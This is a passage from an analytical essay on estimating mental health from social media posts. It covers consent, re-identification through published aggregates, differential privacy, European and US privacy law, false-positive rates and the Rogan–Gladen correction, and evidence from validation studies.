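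Reddit moderators can reasonably decide whether researchers may recruit in their forum, but not whether thousands of strangers should accept a psychiatric label. They are the obvious people to ask for permission because they know their members and can announce a study to them, but they are volunteers, and usually nobody elected them. Moderators of a community that promotes disordered eating would also have strong reasons to refuse, although Chu and colleagues think community estimates are most needed there.

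Asking the members is fairer, and researchers could hold a vote. The majority would decide for the minority, and outvoted members could delete their posts but would still belong to the community that the estimate described. Forum membership also changes constantly, so many of the people who wrote the posts would have left before the vote, and new members would be bound by a decision they had no part in. Researchers studying a cluster of retweeters would first have to tell people that they belonged to it, which would be unwelcome news if the cluster were called "pro-eating-disorder".

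Barocas and Nissenbaum suggest learning from medicine, where reviewers must judge that a study's likely benefits justify its risks before patients are asked to consent. For community estimates, reviewers would need to know who will receive the figures and what the recipients may do with them. Members or their representatives could then agree to particular uses, such as planning counselling services, and refuse others, such as advertising. The Havasupai dispute is a good reason to list the uses specifically, because a broad consent form let each side believe it had agreed to something different. But such an agreement binds only those who make it. Once researchers publish a county's score, it would take a law to stop an insurer from using it.

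## Whether community estimates still use individuals' data

All four routes to a community estimate begin with posts that individual people wrote. Chu and colleagues argue that aggregation answers the privacy objection, but that depends on when the data are aggregated and what the researchers keep afterwards. An insurer can also misuse a county's depression score without knowing any resident's name.

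### Following the posts

The method that averages individual users' scores creates the most sensitive records. Mangalik and colleagues kept each tweet's date, text and county, along with a unique identifier for the user. Their software scored each user for depression and anxiety every week before averaging, so someone who tweeted steadily through 2019 and 2020 could have 208 scores, forming a two-year record of their mood that they never asked for. The team published only the averages and had no interest in individuals, but anyone with the table of user scores could list the accounts in a county with the highest depression scores.

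Scoring people before averaging across a county stops a few very active accounts from dominating the result. It makes the county figure more accurate, but it also produces a psychiatric estimate of each person scored. Researchers could delete the personal scores after averaging them, though they would have to start again if they found a mistake.

Location adds to the risk because a tweet's coordinates can point to a house or a clinic. Mangalik and colleagues sensibly kept only the county, but even a rough location helps to identify someone when combined with other facts. In *Differential Privacy*, Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018) describe how, in the 1990s, graduate student Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's hospital records in a supposedly anonymous dataset using only his ZIP code, birth date and sex, which she got from a voter list.

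Researchers can estimate a community's mental health without scoring any individual. The model uses only how often each word appears in a county's tweets, so they can delete the tweets after counting the words. They still have to collect the tweets and work out where each user lives. The same model could also be run on one person's word counts, though the estimate would probably be poor.

Counting posts is less private than it looks. Gulino and Petrucci scored each Reddit post by the emotions a language model found in it. A post gets three points for suicidal intent, two each for hopelessness and worthlessness, and one for each of the other five emotions. A post with seven or more points counts as "high alert".

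Charting each forum by month requires only the score, forum and month of each post, but Reddit also displays usernames. Anyone who grouped the scores by username could rank people by apparent depression without further modelling. Removing usernames gives only partial protection, because a search for a post's exact words can lead back to its author.

Gulino and Petrucci warn against applying their results to individuals, and they ran the model on their own hardware, so they didn't have to send distressed people's posts to an AI company. But they also call the system a "triage tool". Triage means deciding which patients need help first, so it applies to individuals rather than to a whole forum. The term may just be loose wording, but if they mean it literally, using the tool that way would require finding the people who wrote the posts.

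### What a community-tuned model keeps

Chu and colleagues' method still uses individuals' data, although it looks like the safest of the four because they questioned models and never scored a Twitter user. Their clustering sorted users into groups, and almost 85,000 people were in a group labelled "pro-eating-disorder". The method produces a list of those accounts as a by-product, and that list would be at least as damaging as a list of depression scores.

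The posts also remain in the model, because the researchers trained it on them word for word except for links, hashtags and mentions of other users. *DP-CARE*, a study of a privacy-protecting classifier for mental health posts, explains that language models can memorise rare training examples and could reproduce them in response to an ordinary question or a deliberate attack. Removing names doesn't fully solve this, since distinctive phrasing can identify a writer.

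Chu and colleagues filtered out generated tweets that closely matched real ones. This keeps readers of the generated tweets from seeing near-copies, but someone with access to the model could generate new tweets without the filter. They also preferred to train on ordinary-looking tweets, which probably protected users more, since models are more likely to memorise unusual ones. They acknowledge that someone could piece together details from their dataset and identify users who thought they were anonymous, and they promise to share the code only with researchers who have legitimate purposes.

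### Estimating a share without classifying anyone

Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, observe that social scientists usually want to know what share of a set of documents falls into a category, not which documents do. In their method, researchers read and label a small sample by hand, and software then estimates the shares in the remaining documents without labelling any of them.

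A simplified example with one word shows how this is possible. Suppose the word "exhausted" appears in 60% of the posts that readers labelled as distressed and in 10% of the others. In a large unread collection, it appears in 20% of posts. If p is the share of distressed posts in that collection, then

0.6 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.2

which gives p = 0.2, so a fifth of the posts are distressed. Nobody knows which fifth. The real method uses many combinations of words, so that one odd word can't spoil the answer.

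Estimating the share of distressed people in a community from labelled texts depends on distressed people writing the same way in the labelled and unlabelled collections. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev, in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, note that the estimates can suffer when the meaning of language changes between the two or when the categories are too alike. Most of the later methods for estimating shares described in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) start from a classifier's decision or probability for each document. Earlier tests of such estimates mostly evaluated one sample at a time, whereas a health department usually wants to compare places.

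The original method is the most attractive for privacy because it produces no table of scored posts that someone could sort by author. But someone still has to read the labelled sample, and people in Ford and colleagues' survey minded human readers more than software. The method also estimates a share of posts, not of people, unless researchers first group the posts by person, which requires usernames again. The mathematics also allows someone to treat a single user's posting history as the collection of documents and estimate what share of that user's posts are distressed.

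### Working backwards from a published rate

Even if researchers delete everything except the final figures, those figures can sometimes expose a person. Suppose a charity publishes the share of a support forum's users whom its software flags as depressed, and it goes from 40 of 200 one week to 41 of 201 the next. A member who knows that exactly one person joined in between, and who it was, can compare the figures and conclude that the software flagged the newcomer.

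The member can be certain about the newcomer only if nobody else's result changed. Over a week, one person could drop below the threshold while another rose above it, so the member might suspect the newcomer wrongly, which is hardly better for the newcomer. Comparing two figures from the same week removes this doubt. If one researcher counted everybody in the forum and another left out accounts less than a week old, the difference between their results would expose a lone new member. Nissim and colleagues describe a similar case in which two professors, unaware of each other's work, publish figures on wealthy students a month apart. Each figure is harmless alone, but a classmate compares them and learns about the family of a student who has just left, which neither professor could easily have prevented.

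The same method works on averages. In an example from OpenDP, a project that makes privacy software, a class of 40 has an average grade of 90, and when one student leaves, the average rises to 91. The total falls from 3,600 to 3,549, so the student's grade was 51. A county's depression score is also an average, but with 200 users scored from 0 to 5, one person can move it by only about 0.025, so rounding to one decimal place would usually hide that change.

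More elaborate attacks use many figures at once. In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) tested one on US Census Bureau data. Their attacker knows everything about a target except one sensitive fact, and knows that nobody else in the data shares the target's other characteristics. The software first checks whether only one value of the missing fact fits all the published counts. If several fit, it estimates which is most likely. The researchers assigned the sensitive fact at random, so the attacker could infer it only from the published figures, not from general patterns.

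The attack correctly identified 14% of cases while wrongly flagging only one person in a thousand. The researchers had released fewer figures than there were people, and they conclude that aggregation alone isn't enough to protect privacy. A single weekly average per county gives an attacker far less information than detailed census tables do. The risk would grow if a health department broke the figures down by age, sex and ethnicity, which it would want to do to target help.

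### Adding noise

Differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures, is the most rigorous defence against this kind of attack. A setting called epsilon controls how much one person's data may affect the result. Nissim and colleagues explain that a smaller epsilon gives more privacy but less accuracy, and suggest values between about 0.001 and 1.

They also work out what epsilon means for someone's reputation. Suppose an observer would estimate from everyone else's data that a certain person has a 10% chance of being depressed. If the researchers include that person's data with an epsilon of 0.1, the observer's estimate can rise to at most about 11%. With an epsilon of 1, it can reach 23%, so the observer could still learn a fair amount.

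The amount of noise depends on how far one person can move the result:

typical noise ≈ (range of scores ÷ number of people) ÷ epsilon

On a scale from 0 to 100, one person can change the average of 200 people by at most 0.5 points, so differential privacy with an epsilon of 1 typically adds about half a point of noise. That is tolerable because the ordinary uncertainty in a sample of 200 is already about 1.4 points if people's scores typically differ from the average by 20 points.

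With 20 people, the typical noise is 5 points. This matters because Mangalik and colleagues suggest using their method inside organisations, such as in an opt-in programme for hospital or legal office messaging systems. If the average for a ward of 20 nurses rose from 40 to 45, the manager couldn't tell whether the nurses were struggling or the rise was just noise. Without the noise, the manager might be able to work out which nurse was struggling.

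Reweighting a sample, as Mangalik and colleagues did, also makes it harder to hide each person's contribution. If one user has a weight of 3 and the other 199 have a weight of 1, that user can move the average by about 1.5 points, so the noise would have to be three times as large as with equal weights. Someone with several accounts also gets weaker protection if the software treats each account as a separate person.

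Frequent publication is the hardest problem. Each new figure reveals a little more about the same people, and the epsilons of successive releases add up. A county that publishes a weekly score with an epsilon of 1 reaches a total of 52 by the end of the year, far beyond the range in which the guarantee is meaningful. Keeping the yearly total at 1 would require a weekly epsilon of 1/52, and the typical noise for a county with 200 users would be 26 points. More refined accounting reduces this noise considerably. Even if the epsilons are simply added, a county with 5,000 users could publish weekly with about one point of noise. A county with 200 users could publish quarterly with about two points, but weekly figures for small places were the main attraction of using social media.

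The county measure has no such protection. Its minimum of 200 users is meant for reliability, not privacy. A larger group reduces each person's effect on the score, but a minimum doesn't prevent subtraction, as the forum with 200 and then 201 users shows. I would be surprised if anyone had exposed a Twitter user from the county scores, since people's scores change every week and few outsiders know who was in the sample. A differentially private release would not depend on either condition.

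Adding noise is practical for statistics about areas such as counties and ZIP codes. For *Social capital I*, a study of friendships and economic mobility, Meta shared only statistics for such areas, with noise added by methods from differential privacy. The review *Anonymization* reports that Microsoft published estimates of broadband coverage for about 32,000 US ZIP codes with an epsilon of 0.2, but it finds only a small number of real uses of differential privacy. In March 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, published its final *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST calls the technology relatively mature but says that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well.

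When researchers add the noise themselves, differential privacy protects only what they publish. Adding noise to every county average would not have made Mangalik and colleagues' table of personal scores any less sensitive. In another version of the technique, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so no one has to be trusted with the raw data, but this can't protect posts that are already public.

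### Inferred mental health in European law

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to public posts as well as private ones, because a username relates to a person. It also covers organisations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. It may well have protected some members of Chu and colleagues' Spanish and Portuguese clusters.

The GDPR defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal their health status, and it bans using such data unless an exception applies. SCL's 2016 article argued that ordinary posts become sensitive data once software uses them to predict mental health. The EU's Court of Justice moved in that direction in August 2022, when it considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some officials to publish the name of their spouse or partner. The court held that the names were sensitive data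 because a reader could deduce an official's sexual orientation from them.

Two later rulings rejected the obvious objections. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the ban applies even if the information revealed is wrong and even if the company wasn't trying to obtain it. In 2024 it decided that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though the customer might be buying for someone else. The court hasn't ruled on a depression score that software derived from someone's tweets, but the same reasoning would very likely apply, and a company couldn't avoid the ban by arguing that the score was unreliable.

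Individual-level inference therefore needs explicit consent or an exception. One exception covers information that a person has "manifestly made public", which probably includes a diagnosis in a public profile but not a depression that software detects from someone's pronouns. SCL's article drew a similar line between complaining publicly about work and leaving clues in the timing of one's posts. The exception for saving lives, like the one Samaritans claimed for Radar, applies only to people who are incapable of consenting, which most Facebook users aren't. This helps explain why Meta's full suicide detection system doesn't run in the EU.

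### Where the statistical exception stops

The GDPR is more permissive about community estimates. It lets national or EU law permit the use of health data for research and statistics, with safeguards such as replacing names with codes. Researchers may not have to notify everyone individually if that would take disproportionate effort. According to its preamble, statistical results are aggregate data, not personal data, and nobody should use them to support decisions about a particular person.

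The GDPR normally doesn't cover a county's published average, but it does cover collecting the tweets and scoring the users, even if the users' scores are deleted an hour later. Researchers who pool posts before scoring them can better argue that they aren't processing health data, since they never infer any individual's health, but posts in which people describe their own diagnoses contain health data from the start.

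The condition about decisions matters most for online communities. Sending counsellors to a county with high estimated anxiety isn't a decision about any particular resident, but removing posts by members of a high-risk online community comes much closer to being one. A platform that removed them would struggle to defend the earlier steps as statistical work.

The preamble also excludes anonymous information, from which nobody could identify the person by any method they are reasonably likely to use. A file of word-for-word tweets fails this test, even with the usernames removed. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that coded data may be personal for an organisation that can decode them and not for one that can't. That could help a university that receives only scores and codes, but not one that also receives the posts. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together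 national regulators, said that an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant. Whoever holds a community-tuned model would have to test how likely extraction is, and filtering the model's output once doesn't do that.

### Emotion recognition and text

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban therefore applies to software that infers emotions from the way a person types, but not to software that infers them from the content of written text, such as a social media post.

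An employer in the EU is banned from using webcams to judge whether nurses are sad, but the ban doesn't stop it from running their messages through a depression word list. The GDPR still applies, and the employer would struggle to get valid consent because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their boss.

### What American rules leave out

As of 2026, by contrast, the main US health privacy law, HIPAA, protects information according to who holds it. It covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle data for them. It therefore protects a depression score in a hospital's records, but generally not the same score on a social media company's server or in a university's analysis of tweets.

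The federal rules on research with human subjects apply mainly to research that the government funds, although many universities follow them more widely. Companies studying their own users are usually exempt. Mangalik and colleagues' ethics board decided that the county study wasn't human subjects research, because it used only existing public data.

Even when the rules apply, they fit community estimates poorly. Under them, ethics boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among its risks. That excludes most group harm, which usually comes from how someone uses the findings. Since 2018 the rules have also excluded surveillance by public health authorities from their definition of research. A health department that commissioned weekly depression scores might therefore need no research review, while a professor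 who interviewed 20 residents would.

Some states have gone further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning, and generally requires consent. It excludes information that people have made public, but it is unclear whether that exclusion covers conclusions that software draws from public posts. It also excludes data that nobody can reasonably link to a person, so it would not normally cover a county's average. Neither the American nor the European rules give the county's residents a say in who uses that average.

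## How often people are wrongly labelled

How often software wrongly labels people depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and how common the condition is.

If 10% of a platform's 10,000 users are depressed, software that detects depression with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity will flag 800 of the 1,000 depressed users and miss 200. It will also flag 900 of the 9,000 users who aren't depressed, so 900 of the 1,700 flagged users, or 53%, are wrongly labelled.

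Most of the flags are wrong even though the software is right about 89% of users. Well people outnumber depressed people nine to one, so a small share of the first group is bigger than a large share of the second. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

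The share of wrong flags is much higher when a condition is rarer. If only 1% of users had the condition, the same software would flag 80 people correctly and 990 wrongly, so about 93% of its flags would be mistakes. Suicide prevention faces this problem because few users are in immediate danger at any one time.

Testing the software on equal numbers of ill and well people makes wrong flags look rarer than they would be where few people are ill. With 5,000 of each, it would flag 4,000 people correctly and 500 wrongly, so only 11% of its flags would be mistakes. Overall accuracy can also mislead when few people are ill. Software that never flagged anyone on the 10,000-user platform would label 90% of users correctly, compared with 89% for the software above. *An in-depth exploration of machine learning methods for mental health state detection* found that studies often report only overall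 measures on such unbalanced data, which can make the software look better at finding ill people than it is.

### Correcting a total

Now suppose a health department wants to know the platform's depression rate and doesn't care who the 1,700 people are. The raw figure is 17%, which is nearly double the truth. But if the department knows how often the software makes each kind of mistake, it can work out the true share, p:

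0.80 × p + 0.10 × (1 − p) = 0.17

This gives p = 0.10. The reasoning is the same as in the example of the word "exhausted", with a flag in place of the word. Epidemiologists call the general version the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.07 ÷ 0.70, which is 10%.

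The formula gives the right rate without identifying any of the 900 mistakes. Correcting the individual labels would mean assessing all 1,700 people. This is probably the best statistical argument for estimating rates in communities, because software that is wrong about most of the people it flags can still give an accurate total.

Trends are even easier to estimate. As long as the error rates stay the same, each percentage-point increase in the true rate raises the raw rate by 0.7 points. If depression on the platform rose from 10% to 15%, the raw rate would rise from 17% to 20.5%. A department that didn't know the error rates would underestimate the rise but still detect it.

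The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered the estimated rate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the result was compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 10%. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which another study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

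The error rates also have to be right for the group being studied. Suppose 10% of the platform's users are depressed and the department assumes a specificity of 90%. If the users joke about misery more than most people do and the real specificity is 85%, the software will flag 21.5% of them, and the formula will give a depression rate of about 16%. If the real specificity is 95%, the formula will give less than 4%. Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer, such as a rate below zero, which at least shows the researchers that an error rate is wrong.

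No existing community estimate in this field has error rates reliable enough to apply the correction. Mangalik and colleagues' county scores are averages on a scale, with no cut-off between ill and well, and nobody knows the sensitivity of a community-tuned model that answers a questionnaire. The correction shows what a community estimate could achieve if someone checked the software on a proper sample of the community.

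### When the rate is right and the label is wrong

Findings about whole communities can also lead to individuals being mislabelled. Suppose researchers correctly flag an online community where the true rate of illness is 30%, three times the rate on the platform as a whole. Anyone who then treats every member as ill will be wrong about 70% of them, compared with 53% for software that flags people one by one.

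Averages make the ecological fallacy easy to commit. Suppose ten members of a forum fill in a questionnaire about weight worries, scored from 0 to 100. Two score 90 and eight score 15, so the average is 30. In a second forum, everyone scores 25. The first forum has the higher average, but if you pick one member at random from each, the one from the second forum will be more worried 80% of the time.

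Membership is still evidence about a person. Someone from a community where 30% of members are ill is three times as likely to be ill as the average user, and a doctor who knew this might reasonably ask a few more questions. But concluding from membership alone that the person is ill would be a fallacy.

A community's label can describe its members poorly. Chu and colleagues, for example, rated a keto and diet community of about 34,500 members as high-risk, based on a tuned model's answers. They trained that community's model on at most 10,000 tweets, so at least 24,500 members contributed nothing to it. The one training tweet they print for this community reads like an advertisement. According to GPT-4's summary, members posted low-carb recipes, discussed keto as a treatment for various health conditions and argued about whether doctors should prescribe obesity drugs to children. Some members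 may have followed the diet for medical reasons or just liked the recipes.

The rating also can't show whether 5% or 50% of members are at risk, because it is based on a model's most common answers. Even if 30% were at risk, a platform that treated the whole community as ill would be wrong about roughly 24,000 people.

If 30% of a community is ill, the kind of ban that Chu and colleagues warn about would remove more than two well people for each ill one, and it isn't clear that losing their accounts and the friends they made there would help the ill members. A member would also find it hard to appeal, because proving that they are well wouldn't contradict the claim that 30% of the community is ill. Someone whom software flags individually can at least argue that it is wrong about them.

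For individuals, the harm from a false flag depends on what it triggers. If the platform in the first example sent the police to everyone its software flagged, 900 of the 1,700 visits would go to people who weren't depressed. Facebook's reviewers may keep its share of mistaken visits much lower, but the company hasn't published that share.

### What happens when the test is a patient

A sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% are generous assumptions. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, a 2020 review, noted that studies reported accuracy of 80 to 90% for conditions from depression to schizophrenia. But most of those studies trained and tested their models on the same kind of stand-in label.

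Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, ran the test on patients that De Choudhury described. It concerned schizophrenia, and it compared three common stand-ins, all from Twitter:

- following the account of a schizophrenia support organisation (861 people)
- stating a diagnosis in a tweet (412)
- stating a diagnosis that two psychiatrists, after reading the surrounding tweets, judged to be genuine (153)

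The researchers trained one model on each group, along with a matched group of other Twitter users. The data for a fourth model came from 88 patients and 55 healthy volunteers, whose condition the researchers knew and who had agreed to share their Facebook and Twitter archives. The researchers kept 20 of the patients and 9 of the volunteers out of the training and tested all four models on them.

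The three stand-in models were right 89%, 72% and 80% of the time on data like their training data, but 21%, 48% and 55% of the time on the patients and volunteers. The model trained on followers was the most accurate on the first kind of data and the least accurate on the patients and volunteers, where it flagged 2 of the 20 patients and 5 of the 9 healthy people. Even the model made with the psychiatrists' help flagged 8 of the 9 healthy people. Calling everyone a patient would have been right 69% of the time, more often than any of the three models.

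The errors reflect what the models had learned. People who follow a support organisation talk about mental health as a subject, so the first model flagged a healthy volunteer who joked about being mentally ill. It also treated swearing as a sign of health and so missed a patient who swore a lot. Another model missed a patient who posted mainly about travel and hobbies.

The model trained on patients was right 76% of the time. It wrongly flagged only one healthy person but missed six patients. It clearly did better than the other three models, but it got only two more answers right than if it had labelled everyone a patient.

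A test on 29 people can't give precise figures. The comparison is also flawed because the stand-in models were trained on Twitter data, while 99% of the posts in the patient archives came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues checked that the patients' language was similar on the two sites, but some of the drop in performance probably comes from the change of platform and not from bad labels. Anyone using such a model would still have to deal with both problems.

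The labelled users may also be unrepresentative. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* points out that people who announce a diagnosis on Twitter aren't hiding it, so they probably aren't the undiagnosed people such software is meant to find. They may also tweet more about their condition, which makes it look easier to detect. When other researchers identified people by their posts in a mental health forum and tested the software only on what they wrote elsewhere, accuracy was much worse.

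Some stand-in labels are wrong. *WPG-MoE* (2026), a paper on a depression detector, reports what people found when they reread the posts behind an existing dataset. One account was labelled as having no self-reported diagnosis, although its owner had written about a recent diagnosis, medication and treatment. Other accounts were labelled positive, but their remaining posts didn't mention depression, anxiety or treatment. Sensitivity and specificity measured against labels like these will be wrong, and so will any prevalence estimate that uses them in the Rogan–Gladen formula.

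### Has the field caught up?

Clinical validation is still rare. *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data* (He, He and Liu, 2026) reviewed 136 journal articles published from 2021 to the start of 2026. Of these, 104 took their labels from the platform itself, for example from forums, hashtags or users' self-descriptions. Seven used questionnaires and six used clinical or service records. The review left out conference papers, which are important in computer science, but nothing suggests that conferences are stricter about labels.

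There is better evidence from outside social media. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) combined studies that used a questionnaire or a clinician, rather than the text, to determine who was depressed. It excluded studies that relied only on social media, partly because many of those datasets use the same posts both to define depression and to predict it. The texts were mostly interviews and answers to open questions. The pooled sensitivity was 76%, and the average of sensitivity and specificity was 71%. Together these imply a specificity of roughly 66%, which is imprecise because the two averages come from different sets of studies. In the 10,000-user example, these rates would produce 760 correct flags and 3,060 false ones, so 80% of the flagged people would not be depressed.

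*Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) also covers only properly labelled studies, because weak labels had made most earlier reviews less reliable.

The few social media studies that have independent labels report modest results. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* cites one that compared 683 people's Facebook posts with their medical records. Given one person with a recorded depression diagnosis and one without, its model would rank the diagnosed person as more likely to be depressed 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression*, from August 2026, asked people aged 50 and over whether they had ever had depression and then analysed their public posts. Among 210 Bluesky users, those with a history of depression wrote more negatively,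 but the correlation was only −0.16. The study used a simple word-based score for positive and negative tone, so a better model might find a stronger link.

Newer language models also mislabel many users. In *Words Are the Voice of the Mind*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had several models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimate Reddit users' answers to a depression questionnaire from their posts. The total score puts each user in one of four bands, from minimal to severe. The models chose the right band for between 16% and 52% of users, depending on the model, method and dataset, while picking a band at random would be right 25% of the time. Part of the improvement came from a method that first summarises a user's personality and habits and then looks for evidence on each question. In the best case, the predicted totals were on average 84% of the way to a perfect match with the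 real ones, but a total can be that close and still fall in the wrong band.

### Close scores, wrong people

In November 2026, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues studied this question in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, using data from 80 adolescents. The participants came from a study that had deliberately recruited many young people at raised risk of suicide. They donated their private Instagram messages and filled in eight questionnaires about their experiences over the past month. They gave consent, as did a parent of those under 18, so the study has little in common with scanning public posts. The researchers acknowledge that this consent didn't cover the participants' friends and other contacts, who wrote more than two-thirds of the 2.4 million messages. Software removed identifying details, no researcher read the messages, and the ten language models ran inside the team's own secure system.

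Each model searched a participant's messages from the past month for passages relevant to a questionnaire and then predicted the participant's score. The figures below are averages across the ten models with the search method that worked best overall.

| What the questionnaire measured | Closeness to the reported score | Right quarter of the scale | Correlation with reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|
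| Bad experiences with peers | 91.6% | 90.4% | 0.27 |
| Discrimination | 87.2% | 61.0% | 0.31 |
| Talking about mental health online | 82.0% | 50.7% | 0.38 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83.3% | 51.4% | −0.14 |
| Feeling of belonging | 76.1% | 30.6% | 0.05 |
| Problematic internet use | 74.0% | 35.8% | −0.23 |
| Social media disturbing sleep | 73.9% | 29.5% | 0.05 |
| Support from friends and followers | 69.4% | 26.1% | −0.22 |

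The closeness figures in the first column of numbers are high, but they could be high even if the models could not tell people apart. If everyone in a group scored between 40 and 60 out of 100, software that ignored the messages and predicted 50 every time would never be more than 10 points out, so its closeness would be at least 90%. The models did something similar. Their predictions of how much people compare themselves with others varied less than half as much as the real scores.

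The correlations show that the models couldn't tell participants apart on five of the eight questionnaires. With about 80 participants, a correlation of −0.14 is hard to distinguish from zero, so the models probably had no useful information and weren't systematically ranking people in reverse order. They did somewhat better on discrimination, bad experiences with peers and conversations about mental health, which can all happen in the messages themselves, but even there the best correlation was 0.38.

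The researchers then read 204 of the models' explanations, with the private content masked. Many of the worst errors came from assuming that participants felt supported because others had offered support. A participant may get many kind messages because things are going badly. One model predicted a support score of 3.8 for a participant who had reported 0, citing friends who listened and offered practical help. Another cited affectionate messages and predicted the maximum belonging score of 7 for someone who had answered 2.

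Missing evidence also misled the models. One found nothing linking a participant's anxiety to social media, so it predicted a score of 0 for problematic use, when the real score was 3.33. Another treated a participant's replies to distressed friends as evidence that the participant often talked about mental health difficulties, and predicted 3.5 against a reported score of 0. Outside the laboratory, this second kind of error can make someone who supports distressed friends appear to be in distress themselves.

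These results call for caution, partly because the questionnaires asked about social media generally while the models saw only Instagram, so some participants may have had support or arguments elsewhere. The researchers used models they could run themselves, and a stronger model might be better at working out who a message is about. Ding and colleagues argue that no model can find a feeling the messages don't contain, which seems right, although a stronger one might get more out of indirect hints. The study measured social experiences, not illness, so it gives no rate of false diagnoses.

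The study also slightly weakens the case for community estimates. The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct a total for errors, but only if the software flags ill and well people at different rates. When sensitivity plus specificity equals 1, the software flags both groups equally often and the formula divides by zero. A model that gives everyone a typical score has much the same defect. It will get the average right in a typical community but miss a community that is much worse off, which is the one a health department wants to find.

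### Letting a person check

Developers usually reply that their software is only a first step. The ethics statement for *PAT* (2026), another depression detector, describes it as a preliminary research tool that can't replace professional assessment. Facebook's reviewers similarly provide a human check on its software.

A second check can greatly reduce the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose reviewers look at the 1,700 flagged users from the first example, and they too recognise 80% of the depressed people and 90% of the well ones. They would confirm 640 of the 800 correct flags and 90 of the 900 false ones, so 12% of the remaining flags would be wrong. However, the two steps together would miss 360 of the 1,000 depressed users, compared with 200 for the first step alone.

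That calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's. But both rely on the same posts, so a reviewer may misread the same grim joke that the software misclassified, and neither can detect a feeling that the user never wrote about. A clinician who talks to the person gets new information, and so has a much better chance of catching the error.

Concentrating on low-confidence cases, as Chu and colleagues recommend, would miss some of the worst mistakes. Rizwan and colleagues tried an earlier program for sorting tweets into symptoms of depression. It had scored about 0.9 out of 1 in testing, but it gave confident symptom scores to tweets such as sports banter. It had been trained only on sentences that did describe symptoms.

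### Using the scores only to offer help

Another reply is that false labels do little harm if they lead only to an offer of help. In the first example, 900 well people would scroll past a helpline number, and 800 depressed people would see it. An offer to a whole community is even easier to defend. If a platform showed the keto community a link to information about eating disorders, it wouldn't matter much that most members didn't need it.

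This is a good argument, but it weakens the case for the software. If showing a helpline to a well person has almost no downside, the platform could show it to all 10,000 users and also reach the 200 depressed ones whom the software missed. The software is useful only when help is too scarce or too intrusive to offer to everyone, such as a counsellor's time or a police visit, and then mistakes are serious. Supporters can fairly answer that people ignore messages that everyone gets, and that a well-timed message may work better. That would need testing, and a well-timed message would also tell some well people that a computer has labelled them ill.

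Ding and colleagues suggest a more modest role for the software, though they haven't tested it. The software could report what it observed, such as friends offering help in several conversations, without inferring how the person felt about it. If the evidence were too thin, it could give no score or ask the person directly. Asking lets a well person correct a mistake before it has consequences, which neither a hidden score nor a community label does. It works less well for people who hide how they feel, since they can give a false answer to software as easily as to a doctor.

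## Which members a community estimate leaves out

The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct for software that misreads posts, but not for people who didn't post. A community estimate can miss people who aren't on the platform, people who are on it but don't post, and people who post but write or think differently from the majority. The estimate would still be roughly right if the people it missed were, on average, as mentally healthy as everyone else, but this is unlikely because illness and stigma affect who posts and what they write.

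### Rural counties that look well

Iacus, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index*, estimated well-being in US counties from 2.6 billion tweets posted between 2013 and 2023. They trained a small language model on tweets that human coders had checked, then used it to rate every tweet on 46 aspects of well-being, including depression.

The study compared Twitter depression scores with county figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, for the share of adults with at least 14 days of poor mental health in the past month. The US government grades counties from 1, the most urban, to 9, the most rural. The CDC figure rises by 0.39 percentage points with each step towards the rural end, or about 3 points across the whole scale. The Twitter score, which runs from −1 to 1, falls by 0.00095 per step, or less than 0.01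 in total. It therefore hardly distinguishes cities from the countryside, and the small difference it does show is in the opposite direction from the CDC figure.

Iacus and colleagues attribute the mismatch to stigma and poor broadband, which make rural people less likely to express distress online. Suppose 15% of adults in a rural county are distressed and one in ten of them tweets about it, while 12% of adults in a city are distressed and one in five of them tweets about it. Then 15 of every 1,000 adults in the rural county tweet about distress, compared with 24 in the city, so the city would look worse off to anyone judging by tweets.

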